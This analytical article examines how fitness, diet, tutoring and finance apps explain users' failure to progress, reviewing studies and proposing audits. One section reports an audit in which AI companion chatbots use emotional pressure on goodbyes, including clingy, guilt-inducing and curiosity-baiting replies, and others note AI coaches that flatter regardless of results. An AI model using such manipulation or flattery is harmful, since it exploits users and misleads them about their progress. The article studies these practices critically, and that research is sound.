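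Many runners and cyclists objected that the summaries treated slow sessions as poor ones. The feature described uphill runs as "slower than usual" even though Strava had recorded the climb. A mountain biker wrote that every ride came out below their weekly average, though rough ground slows riders down, and another user had been slowed by a headwind. In one screenshot, the summary described a successful interval session as slower than usual, presumably because the rests between the fast stretches lowered the average.

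In Weiner's terms, these sessions were slow because the task was hard or because the athlete had chosen to go slowly. The summaries didn't call anyone lazy, but when a message reports a slower pace and leaves out the hill, runners may look for the cause in themselves. Most people on the forum could correct for this because they knew they had just run up a hill, but a beginner looking back over two months of "slower than usual" might not be able to.

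Other users complained that the praise never varied. One had liked it until they realised that "it was always going to be positive, regardless of how bad I am". Someone recovering from shoulder surgery was congratulated on a pace that was limited by how little they could move, and another user got "smashed it, mate" for a recovery walk. Some people welcomed the praise, especially beginners and those whose friends never commented on their workouts.

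Constant praise could plausibly help Strava keep its subscribers, but calling a hill run slow doesn't obviously help anyone. Only paying subscribers had the feature at the time, and one wrote that it was the last straw and that they had cancelled. The slow labels meet only the first condition for a self-serving explanation, because they did not reflect evidence that Strava held, but the company had no clear way to gain from them. A crude comparison with a 30-day average would explain them. The praise suits the company better, though a model that tends to flatter would produce it without any instruction. Shalawadi and colleagues did not investigate Strava's motives.

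The study can't show how often the summaries were wrong either, because the researchers analysed people's reactions and not a sample of the messages. They warn that Reddit tends to attract dissatisfied users. Each summary also mainly covered a single workout, and one bad workout is different from two months without progress. Several users wanted the app to look at longer periods and warn them when they were increasing their mileage too fast or when their heart rate suggested that they needed rest. Either problem might stop a runner from improving.

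Strava let users rate each summary on a short menu that ran from "very helpful" to "unhelpful" and "offensive". The ratings could show the company that people disliked a summary, but not that it had missed a hill. If Strava used the ratings to choose between versions of its summaries, it might end up favouring praise, for the same reason that a company testing messages by their effect on renewals might end up blaming users' lack of effort.

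### Reminders, streaks and impossible targets

A second study covers older apps that mostly send fixed reminders. For *Living well?* (2025), Sheen, Porter and colleagues from Loughborough University, University College London and the University of Westminster collected 58,881 posts on X (formerly Twitter) about five of the highest-earning fitness apps. They used a list of positive and negative words to pick out 13,799 negative posts, 61% of which concerned the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. Software then grouped the posts into ten topics, and the researchers read 20 typical posts from each.

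The posts describe shame, irritation and giving up. One person didn't want to answer a reminder to log dinner because they were ashamed of eating a Domino's pizza. Another exercised hard and logged carefully for a day, saw no difference, and went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar. A third was three days short of a 100-day streak when they missed a day of logging and the count reset to zero.

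A streak directs users' attention to days logged rather than kilograms lost, though it gives no reason for failure. Someone who logs for 97 days and loses nothing still has a 97-day streak, while someone who loses five kilograms but forgets to log one dinner goes back to zero. If users see the streak more often than any other number, the app keeps measuring their diligence without ever measuring its own accuracy.

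Some posts describe faults in the product. In MyFitnessPal, users choose a goal weight and the app calculates how much they should eat each day. One user reported a recommendation of minus 700 calories a day. Another couldn't get the app to account for breastfeeding, which uses about 500 extra calories a day according to health advice cited by Sheen and colleagues. A target that ignores those calories is too low, so the mother will probably be hungry and go over it. The app would then record that she ate too much, when the target was wrong.

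Users didn't always hold the apps responsible. One user wrote that MyFitnessPal couldn't contribute to eating disorders because so many people use it in a healthy way. The researchers found that personal responsibility was a recurring theme in posts about the role of such apps in society. This fits the evidence that people often blame themselves when an online programme doesn't work for them.

The study can't show how common any of these experiences are, because the researchers looked for negative posts and many of them were jokes. The word list also wrongly flagged automatic announcements that somebody had lost weight, probably because it counts words like "lost" as negative, and the researchers had to set those topics aside. X closed its data to researchers in February 2023, so the posts date from before most fitness apps had AI coaches. Nobody checked whether the person with the biscuit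 spread had been following the plan.

### What weight-loss companies write about plateaus

Companies also explain failure in web articles for people searching for reasons they aren't losing weight. Noom sells a weight-loss programme of lessons, coaching and a food log. Its article *Here’s why you’re not losing weight (and what to do instead)* is written for readers who eat well, track calories and exercise, but see no change on the scale. It begins with metabolism and hormones, then lists five habits that may be to blame: underestimating food intake, choosing foods that aren't filling, not managing stress, relying on exercise, and sleeping badly.

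All of these can be real causes. For the first, Noom asks whether a dollop of mashed potato was really a quarter of a cup, and recommends measuring cups and a food scale. It doesn't mention that its own calorie target might be too high or that its food data might be wrong. Sheen and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found errors in the calorie figures of apps such as MyFitnessPal, and weighing food more carefully doesn't correct such errors.

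Between the causes and the advice, the page offers access to prescription weight-loss drugs. This is the kind of upsell you would expect from these incentives, since readers see it just after learning why their efforts may be failing. Noom's last piece of advice is to wait, because a plan that was working will probably keep working for someone who sticks with it. That may be sound advice for someone who lost weight for two months and then stopped losing it, but it doesn't apply to the user in the opening example, who has weighed the same for eight weeks and whose plan never worked.

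Organisations with much less to gain than app companies also reassure people about plateaus, so reassurance by itself is not evidence of a slant. An endocrinologist at Cleveland Clinic, a non-profit medical centre, calls plateaus "perfectly normal" in the clinic's *How To Break That Frustrating Weight-Loss Plateau* and adds that nearly everyone has them. A fairer test is whether a company leaves out information that an independent adviser would include.

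Noom's *8 tips for overcoming a weight loss hurdle* supports its reassurance with data from millions of users. It reports that 88% of people hit at least one plateau while losing 10 pounds, and that they average three. The wording suggests that the 88% figure describes people who did lose the 10 pounds. If so, it doesn't show how many people who stall go on to lose the weight, which is what a stalled user needs to know.

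The percentage of successful users who stalled can be very different from the percentage of stalled users who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people try to lose 10 pounds and 300 succeed. If 88% of those 300 stalled on the way, that is 264 people. The other 700 never reached the goal, so all of them stalled at some point. Of the 964 people who stalled, only 27% reached the goal. A reader who concluded from the 88% figure that a stall is usually temporary would be wrong, even though the figure is true. These numbers are invented, but Noom could calculate the real ones from data it already has.

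Noom gives a different explanation when the product is a drug. It tells people whose weight loss has slowed on Zepbound, an injected weight-loss medicine, that they have done nothing wrong and that the medicine hasn't stopped working. It says their bodies are adjusting to a lower weight, and cites clinical trials in which people lost weight fastest in the first 24 weeks and nearly 90% had reached a plateau by about week 72. This explanation protects a product that Noom sells, but it isn't self-serving, because the evidence supports it. Noom also has an innocent reason to emphasize habits less here, since an injection depends less on the user's accuracy than a food log does.

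Noom doesn't always defend the current plan either. Its *Tirzepatide plateau* (2026), which covers the active ingredient in Zepbound, suggests that people who stall for several weeks may want to review their plan with a provider.

Other companies come closer to blaming the product. Weight Watchers explains that a smaller body needs fewer calories, so an eating plan that doesn't adjust can stop weight loss. That is a fault in the plan, but the company calls it "your eating plan", and a member might not think of it as something Weight Watchers designed. Weight Watchers' *How to get past a weight-loss plateau* also acknowledges that people can stall while keeping up the habits that worked before. A banner above the article offers half off a 12-month plan, but it may well appear across the whole site.

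The trainer Heidi Powell, whose Transform app sells diet and exercise programmes, treats both the plan and the user's effort as possible reasons for poor progress in a single answer. Users whose progress slows can ask the app to adjust their plan, and it will lower their calories and change the days on which they eat carbohydrates. But the answer ends by promising that people who follow the programme "WILL" achieve their goals. This implies, before anything has gone wrong, that anyone who fails did not follow the programme, so no result could count against it.

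These are all public pages, written partly to attract new customers. Noom bases its article on the curriculum of its paid programme, so subscribers probably read something similar. But a coach who can see a user's logs might give a quite different answer. A company writing a general article has no evidence about the individual reader to contradict.

### Google's coach

Google's Health Coach has access to its users' data. It runs on Google's Gemini and comes with a $9.99-a-month subscription, according to Android Authority. Google's help page describes a message about sleep each morning, a breakdown with tips for improvement after each workout, and a recap in the evening.

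The page suggests questions for users to ask, including "Is my fitness improving?", but gives no example of what the coach would reply if the answer were no. The product's progress reports show where users are doing well or "need more work", which treats progress as depending on the user's work. But users can also tell the coach that a workout was too hard, ask for an easier one or change the whole plan, so the product allows for the plan being wrong.

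Google also warns that the coach "can make mistakes", but such a general warning is not much use to someone trying to find a particular mistake. A reviewer for TechRadar found that the coach read packaged food exactly from a photo and estimated home-cooked meals reasonably well if the user described them, but that nobody should expect precision from a picture. A user who cooks every night and whose weight isn't changing would benefit if the coach told them this when they asked what went wrong.

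Reviewers disagree about the coach's manner. In Pixels & Pizza's *Google’s new Health Coach is too needy* (2026), a newsletter writer describes importing health records going back to 2011, including a period of steady weight loss. The coach concentrated on the last week or two and advised the writer to be more active. It praised the writer after a good workout, encouraged them after a lazy day, and ended every message with a question. By the third week the writer had almost stopped replying. Android Authority's *Fitbit's new health coach is worse than my mom* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the coach keeps reminding its user to put the phone away at night and take it easy on busy days.

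The newsletter writer's complaint about history matters most when the coach has to explain a lack of progress. To work out why someone isn't losing weight, a coach would want to compare the present with a time when they were. A coach that looks only at two weeks in which the user wasn't very active can say little more than "be more active." That advice may be correct, and it costs the company nothing, but a coach could give it to almost anyone. Two reviewers' accounts aren't enough to establish what the coach usually tells people, and neither reviewer reported asking it to explain a long stall.

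### Replies to a goodbye

The closest measurement of slanted wording in real products comes from AI companions, chatbots that are sold as friends, partners or confidants and don't coach users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Goodbyes matter for revenue because longer use helps the apps earn more from subscriptions, extras and advertising.

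The researchers tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then read all 1,200 replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user talking.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies did so. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. Flourish focuses on well-being, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, and its business model could be part of the reason. But incentives alone don't explain why Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, since both apps carried advertising and sold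 extras.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The bot then gave either a neutral reply or one of five replies modelled on the audit. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these five kinds of reply or a different neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

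| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
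| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 for those who received the neutral reply. They stayed out of curiosity, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any of the tactics. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

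The reply that aroused curiosity held users longest, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit the app, while the clingy and controlling replies made them much more likely to. Something similar may be true of explanations for failure. Users notice a message like "You didn't try hard enough" and may post it on Reddit. "Your results usually show up in week ten" arouses curiosity without offending anyone, so a company that relied on complaints to find its misleading messages would probably miss it. The curiosity tactic also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, which suggests that a coach wouldn't need a long relationship with the user for it to work.

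However, keeping users in a conversation for an extra minute doesn't show that the tactics keep them subscribed for an extra month, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to a bot they had just met. The audit also can't establish whether developers wrote the tactics into the prompts or whether they emerged from training, a question De Freitas and colleagues leave open. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some may be possessive because a user wanted them that way.

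### What an audit of progress messages needs

An audit of coaching apps could copy much of this design, but the auditors would also have to know why each user failed. They could call "Please don't leave" manipulative whatever the facts are, but "You logged too few of your meals" may be true.

Auditors could invent users, as in the proposed laboratory experiment, and enrol them in the real app. Google's coach accepts weight, meals and workouts that users enter by hand, and the newsletter writer loaded years of records from another service. If an app allows that, auditors could give an invented user eight weeks of history in an afternoon; otherwise, they would have to keep the accounts going for eight weeks.

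They would also have to measure the product's faults themselves. For a photo calorie counter, they could cook 30 dinners, weigh every ingredient and compare the true calories with the app's estimates. If the estimates turned out too low, they could invent one user who eats home-cooked food and meets the target according to the app, and another who eats packaged food, which the app reads correctly, and goes well over the target. If the app sent both users the same message, it would not be explaining why either of them was not making progress.

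This audit would show that an explanation was wrong, but not that it contradicted the company's own evidence, because outsiders can't see the company's accuracy tests. To test that, the auditors could send the company their results, wait a few months and repeat the audit. If the app still blamed the logs of people who cook at home, the company could no longer claim it had no evidence that the explanation was wrong.

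The clearest sign of a commercial slant is an explanation that changes with the timing of the question. Auditors could ask an app "Why is nothing changing?" in an ordinary week, on the day before a renewal, after pressing the cancel button and after requesting a refund. The user's records would be identical each time, so they could not account for a change in the explanation. Each question needs a separate account because an AI coach may repeat an earlier answer. With 200 accounts at each of two moments, auditors could usually detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often the app blames the user.

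The auditors should save everything the app sends, including notifications, emails and offers, and note when it sends nothing, since selective silence can also mislead users. They should record the date and the app's version, because companies change their messages often and may be testing several at once. As in the laboratory version, the graders shouldn't know which account or moment a message came from. Running the same cases through a comparable product from a non-profit organisation would help separate what is specific to companies from what anyone would write to a person disappointed with their diet.

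Tutoring apps need a different check on whether students are improving, because the app itself sets the exercises, marks them and reports the score. Auditors could invent a student who practises every day but always adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that a half plus a third makes two-fifths. More practice won't help this student until somebody corrects the rule. A good tutor would point out the mistake. The auditors would count how often the app instead congratulates the student on a 30-day streak, recommends more practice or offers a paid plan. They would also need a separate test of fractions, in case the app's score rises while the student learns nothing.

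Money apps are easier to check because much of the reason for a user's lack of progress is on record. Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into a robo-adviser, a service that invests automatically, and has $9,150 a year later. A 7.5% fall in the funds accounts for $750 of the loss, and the adviser's fee accounts for the other $100. A message that attributes the loss to volatile markets is mostly right but leaves out the fee. If a trading app earns money on every trade, auditors would check whether it attributes losses only to the choice of shares and never to the number of trades. If an app earns a commission on credit cards, they would check whether it advises users whose credit scores haven't moved to pay down a balance or to apply for a new card.

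Auditors can use invented users to test how an app responds to each cause of a stall, but not to estimate how many real people it misleads, because the auditors choose how often each cause appears. Suppose that when an app's own estimates cause a stall, it blames the user 80% of the time. The app would mislead 400 of every 10,000 users who stall if its estimates cause 5% of stalls, and 3,200 if they cause 40%. Messages and logs donated by real users could help show how common each cause is, though volunteers may not be typical and their logs won't always reveal the cause.

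## How often too little effort is the real cause

Nobody has counted the causes in a large sample of users who stopped making progress, but researchers have measured how many people follow their app's plan and how much better those people do.

Lack of effort is the real cause only if the user did less than the plan required and would have made progress by doing all of it. A company can often tell from its logs how much a user did. It is much harder to know what they would have achieved with full effort, and most disputes in this area are about that.

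### Why a careful dieter may not lose weight

Many people who start tracking their food don't keep it up. *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and Manchanda, summarises a study of 45 people in a West Virginia programme. Fifteen tracked on more than two-thirds of days, while 25 tracked on less than a third. The consistent trackers lost an average of 5.6 pounds over 49 weeks.

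Even people who log every day can leave a lot out. *Discrepancy between Self-Reported and Actual Caloric Intake and Exercise in Obese Subjects* (Lichtman et al., 1992) studied ten people who kept failing to lose weight although they said they ate less than 1,200 calories a day. The researchers measured how much energy the participants used and calculated from that how much they must have eaten. The ten had normal metabolisms, but on average they had underreported their food by 47% and overreported their exercise by 51%.

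That supports Noom's advice to buy a food scale, but ten people chosen for their failed diets don't represent everyone who stalls. A photo calorie counter is also supposed to keep users from misjudging portions, so in such an app the same error would be the product's fault.

Estimates of calories burned during exercise are unreliable too. Shcherbina and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, compared seven devices with laboratory equipment while 60 volunteers walked, ran and cycled. The best device was off by an average of 27%, and the worst by 93%. Newer watches may do better. If a watch reads 27% too high, a run that burns 400 calories shows up as 508. If a diet app adds those 508 calories to the day's allowance, a runner who follows it exactly will overeat by 108 calories.

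Apps can also overestimate how much progress a user should make. A common rule equates every 7,700 calories cut with a kilogram lost, so eating 400 fewer calories a day should take off 19 kilograms in a year. But the rule ignores the fact that a lighter body burns less energy. The physiologist Kevin Hall and colleagues (2011) modelled this effect in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight*. They estimate that every 24 calories cut from the daily diet eventually takes off about a kilogram, with half of the loss in the first year. By that estimate, cutting 400 calories a day takes off about 8 kilograms in the first year. If an app uses the simple rule, a person who follows the plan perfectly will seem to have broken it.

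Hall's model predicts that someone who sticks to a diet will keep losing weight, ever more slowly, for about three years. A person who stops losing weight after six months has therefore probably started eating more, and an app that says so is probably right. But eating more doesn't mean they are trying less hard. *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (Polidori et al., 2016) estimates that appetite rises by about 100 calories a day for each kilogram lost. Someone who has lost 5 kilograms therefore wants to eat about 500 calories a day more than before the diet. If they resist half of that urge, they may be trying harder than they did in week one, but their log will show only the 250 extra calories they ate.

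Effort also depends on what the company provides. HealthifyMe, a weight-loss app in India, sells one plan with an AI coach and another that adds a human coach. People who pay for a human coach may be keener to lose weight, so Kapoor and colleagues paired customers on the two plans who had behaved similarly while using the free version. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Can Coach You to Lose Weight*, which describes data on about 65,000 customers, reports that those with only the AI lost 1.5% of their starting weight over three months (a little under 3 pounds), while those who also had a human coach lost 2.7% (about 5 pounds).

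The customers with a human coach also logged far more food, with 44 extra entries a week for men and 59 for women, when the averages were 57 and 47. If human coaching caused that difference, an AI-only customer who hears "You logged too few of your meals" might have logged twice as many with a human coach from the same company. But matching can't remove differences between customers that the app never recorded. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that the weight result would lose statistical significance if some hidden trait, such as determination, made people about 1.3 times as likely to choose a human coach. That isn't a large margin, since determined people might well be that much more likely to pay for one.

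Offering a typical patient an app may change very little. Kapoor and colleagues also summarise a trial in two primary care clinics, where 105 patients got help downloading MyFitnessPal and 107 received their usual care. After six months, the two groups' weight changes differed by only 0.3 kilograms. In another trial, three groups used different versions of a MyFitnessPal programme and each lost between 2.4 and 2.8 kilograms in three months, but there was no group without the app for comparison.

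### Pupils who rarely use their tutor

Schools have better data than diet apps because researchers can randomly choose which classes get the software and then test everyone. The data also show how rarely pupils use the software as advised. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), by the education adviser Laurence Holt, describes a 2022 study by Khan Academy, a non-profit maths practice website. Pupils who used the site for at least 30 minutes a week did better than others by 0.26 standard deviations, but only 4.7% of pupils used it that much.

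Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested what happens when pupils have to turn up. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose some year groups to use Khan Academy in existing daily maths sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. The software included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other year groups had their usual lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

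Pupils in the chosen groups practised for about 30 minutes a week, and their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of the class past about 3% of the others. The researchers point out that Khan Academy produces similar gains per hour without an AI tutor.

Pupils made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% of them sent it at least one message, the median pupil wrote to it on a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most were one-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and some were requests for jokes.

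A company could therefore truthfully tell most of these pupils that they made mistakes and didn't ask for help, but it would find it harder to show that asking would have raised their scores. Pupils who mastered more skills each week did better on the final test, but among pupils who had mastered the same number, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. Keener pupils may chat more anyway, so this comparison can't show how much the tutor helps.

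Other experiments suggest that AI tutoring can work when it takes place. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test of material from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and found that the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging results on a later test when the tutor was built into the exercises, though those gains were only marginally significant.

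The best result from ordinary classrooms comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in randomly chosen classes built half their maths lessons around Gemini for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, put pupils in pairs to work through it with the AI, and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations across all pupils in those classes, including those who missed sessions. Google ran the trial on its own product, but it published its plan beforehand and hired an outside company to write and run the tests.

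In these classes, 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for. That share is about fourteen times the American one, and the timetable and the teachers probably explain most of the difference, rather than greater diligence among pupils in Sierra Leone. The benefit was smaller for pupils who started behind. It fell by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation a pupil began below average, so a pupil who began one below gained only about 0.06. Classmates in the same lessons got very different results, and an app that blamed the weaker results on a lack of effort would often have been wrong. Effort could still explain part of the gap, as one pupil in a pair may have done most of the work.

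An AI tutor might itself reduce students' effort. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports an experiment at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 that randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without an AI study assistant. Where instructors were teaching the same course, students with access to the assistant finished with grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. If the assistant caused both differences, it would be accurate to tell one of these students "you took part less", but the assistant would be the reason.

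There are good reasons to doubt that the assistant lowered grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it. Grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across the courses. For those 15% to account for the whole drop, each would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers could have produced much of the gap. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and nearly all the instructors left it in a mode that simply gives answers.

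In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and 7,200 students took part over three semesters. The students learned more, but their course activity records showed no change in engagement. So a better product can improve results without people becoming more active.

| Study | How much people used the product | Difference in results, in standard deviations |
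|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy's 2022 study, in Holt | 4.7% used it for 30 minutes a week | +0.26 for those pupils |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with little use of the tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 for everyone assigned |
| Google | 69% reached 12 hours in eight weeks | +0.26 for everyone assigned |
| Liu and colleagues | About 15% ever opened it | −0.29 for everyone assigned |

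Khan Academy's figure is the same as Google's, but it describes one pupil in twenty, whereas Google's describes whole classes.

### Money apps and persistence

Day trading is a case where more effort doesn't help. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2020) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's main stock-index futures market between 2013 and 2015. Of the 1,551 people who kept going for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. It found no sign that traders got better with practice. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) found that less than 1% of day traders in Taiwan could reliably make money after fees.

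Traders who give up early have usually done badly, so those who last 300 days should be better than average. If 97% of them lose money, a trading app that tells a losing customer to keep practising is contradicting the evidence. The customer may well have practised too little, but more practice would probably have increased their losses.

With budgeting apps, it is hard to tell whether low use causes money problems or results from them. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) found that users of a personal finance app logged in more after they were paid and less when they were overdrawn. A company that compared frequent users with infrequent ones would therefore find that the frequent users had more money, even if the app had no effect on their finances. It could then tell customers in debt that they were struggling because they didn't check the app, even though many had stopped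 checking because of the debt.

Credit-builder loans show how the same product can suit one customer and harm another. The lender keeps the borrowed money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments, which it reports to the credit bureaus. Burke, Jamison and colleagues tested such a loan with members of an American credit union in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* On average, it had no effect on credit scores. People who had no other loans when they joined did better with it, while those who already had loans did worse. An extra monthly bill is harder to pay for someone who already has several. If such a customer falls behind, the lender can truthfully tell them they missed a payment, but it could have seen the risk when they applied.

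### How effort becomes an advertisement

Companies often report results only for the people who used a product as recommended, an approach called compliant-user analysis. This can be misleading even when the numbers are correct. Suppose 1,000 pupils get a maths app and 60 use it as advised. Those 60 gain 12 points on a test over the year, and the other 940 gain 2. The company can then advertise that pupils who follow the programme gain six times as much as those who don't.

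But the 60 are the sort of pupils who do what a maths app advises. Suppose they would have gained 10 points without the app, by doing homework and paying attention in class, and that the app did nothing for the other 940.

| What the company could report | Points |
|---|---|
| Gain of the 60 pupils who used the app as advised | 12 |
| Gap between them and the other pupils | 10 |
| What the app added for the 60 | 2 |
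| What the app added per pupil, across all 1,000 | 0.12 |

When one of the 940 asks why they aren't improving, the app can use the advertised result to blame their effort. It can answer that pupils who use it as advised gain 12 points, and that this pupil didn't use it that way. The pupil will then expect to gain 10 more points by practising properly. If the app works as well for them as it did for the 60, they will gain only 2 more. The lack of practice therefore explains 2 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 8 come from differences that existed before anyone opened the app. If this pupil uses the app as advised next year and gains 4 points, it may well tell them they still aren't trying hard enough.

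A randomised trial can recover the true figure. A similar school without the app would have 60 diligent pupils gaining 10 points and 940 others gaining 2, an average of 2.48. The school with the app averages 2.60, which is 0.12 points more per pupil. Since only 6% of pupils used the app properly, dividing 0.12 by 0.06 gives the 2 points it added for each of them. The researchers don't need to identify the 60 diligent pupils in the school without the app.

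That division is right only if the app does nothing for pupils who use it less than advised. Google used a similar method to estimate that pupils who completed 12 hours gained 0.38 standard deviations, which is roughly the average gain of 0.26 divided by 69%. This method attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached 12 hours, although those who did 11 hours presumably learned something too. Google's other estimate, 0.016 standard deviations per hour, implies a gain of only about 0.19 for 12 hours.

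Real advertisements usually rely on the simpler comparison. Holt lists results for pupils who used three other maths programs as recommended: 0.20 standard deviations for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL. The share of pupils who did so was similarly low, and Holt notes that studies tend to put that share in a footnote, if they report it at all. American schools that buy programs with certain federal funds need evidence from at least 300 pupils, but those 300 can be any share of the pupils given the program. If 4.7% use a program as recommended, a company can find 300 such pupils among about 6,400.

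The best-known example in weight loss is *Successful weight reduction and maintenance by using a smartphone application*, a 2016 study of Noom by Chin and colleagues. Of the 35,921 users, 77.9% lost weight, and 22.7% lost more than a tenth of their body weight. But the researchers included only people who had recorded data at least twice a month for six months. Someone who had lost nothing after eight weeks and quit would not appear in these figures. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many users would have lost weight by keeping records in a notebook instead.

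Some companies make effort a condition of the claim itself. The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning studied its AI tutor with more than 1,200 students at 36 institutions. *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success* says the tutor can significantly improve grades when students "meaningfully engage" with it. A student whose grades don't improve can't easily refute that, because the lack of improvement can be taken as a sign that they didn't engage enough. Heidi Powell's promise to everyone who follows the Transform programme is hard to refute for the same reason.

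A company can also set the threshold for sufficient use low to show that pupils like its product, or high to show that committed pupils do well. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, though Barshay warns that they may simply have been more motivated. Half of the pupils met that threshold, which is excellent for educational software, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more usual recommendation.

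People without a product to sell also judge a tool by comparing those who used it more with those who used it less. Iowa State University's *AI tutor supports student learning* reports that students who used an AI tutor in one of its courses finished 4.6 percentage points above those who didn't, and that those who used it at least four times finished 9.1 points higher. The university presents this as a sign of the tutor's impact, though students who revise more tend to get better marks with or without AI. So making this comparison doesn't prove a commercial motive.

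However, companies seem to get better results than independent researchers. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Do Developer-Commissioned Evaluations Inflate Effect Sizes?*, compared studies in a US government database of research on school programmes. Studies that developers ran or paid for found substantially larger benefits than independent ones, and the researchers found evidence that better programmes didn't fully explain the gap. The database accepts only studies that meet its standards for research design, so the gap may be larger among all the studies that companies advertise.

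Khan Academy's response to the Tennessee trial shows how a company can choose which accurate figure to emphasise. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan reports the average gains of 0.06 and 0.08 but asks readers to "anchor on" a third figure, 0.14. That is the estimated gain from a full year in the remedial sessions, which two in five pupils had left by the end of the study, many because their maths had improved. This estimate is much better evidence than a compliant-user analysis because it starts from a random comparison. Khan also links to the paper and acknowledges that pupils rarely used the AI tutor.

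But Khan is wrong to write that the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" in the programme. They deliberately included the pupils who had left, and divided the average effect by the share still taking part. Counting only those who stayed would have made Khan Academy seem worse, because the pupils it helped most would have been the first to leave. The researchers also call the resulting estimate an upper bound if pupils keep some of the benefit after leaving.

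### Who is responsible for low use

Companies reply that a product can't help people who don't use it. Holt compares this to medicine. If a doctor prescribes a drug to 100 patients and 95 don't take it properly, few people would blame the manufacturer. A lot of evidence supports this reply, since practice improves people's maths and AI tutors can teach people who engage with them. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

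However, pupils have many reasons for not using software. Some have no quiet place to work at home, and Korbey (2025) reports that teachers must cover too many topics to leave enough time for practice. A Harvard study of DreamBox, which Holt cites, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, tested whether helping schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, to organise and supervise Khan Academy sessions would make the software more effective. Khan puts the gain at 0.45 standard deviations, several times the gain in Tennessee.

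Sometimes the software discourages people. Holt describes a researcher who watched a girl of about 13 click every answer to a question that began "Using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". She didn't know what the question meant, and the program gave her no way to look it up. In another class, pupils avoided the videos that explained their mistakes because the program counted each video as a hint and took points away. In a usage log, the girl and these pupils would all appear not to have made the most of the help available.

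A better design doesn't always fix the problem either. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by itself instead of waiting for a click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put human tutors beside young children to keep them engaged with an AI reading program. The children had been averaging two to five minutes a week, though they were supposed to do two half-hour sessions, according to LA School Report. The tutors added between one and four minutes.

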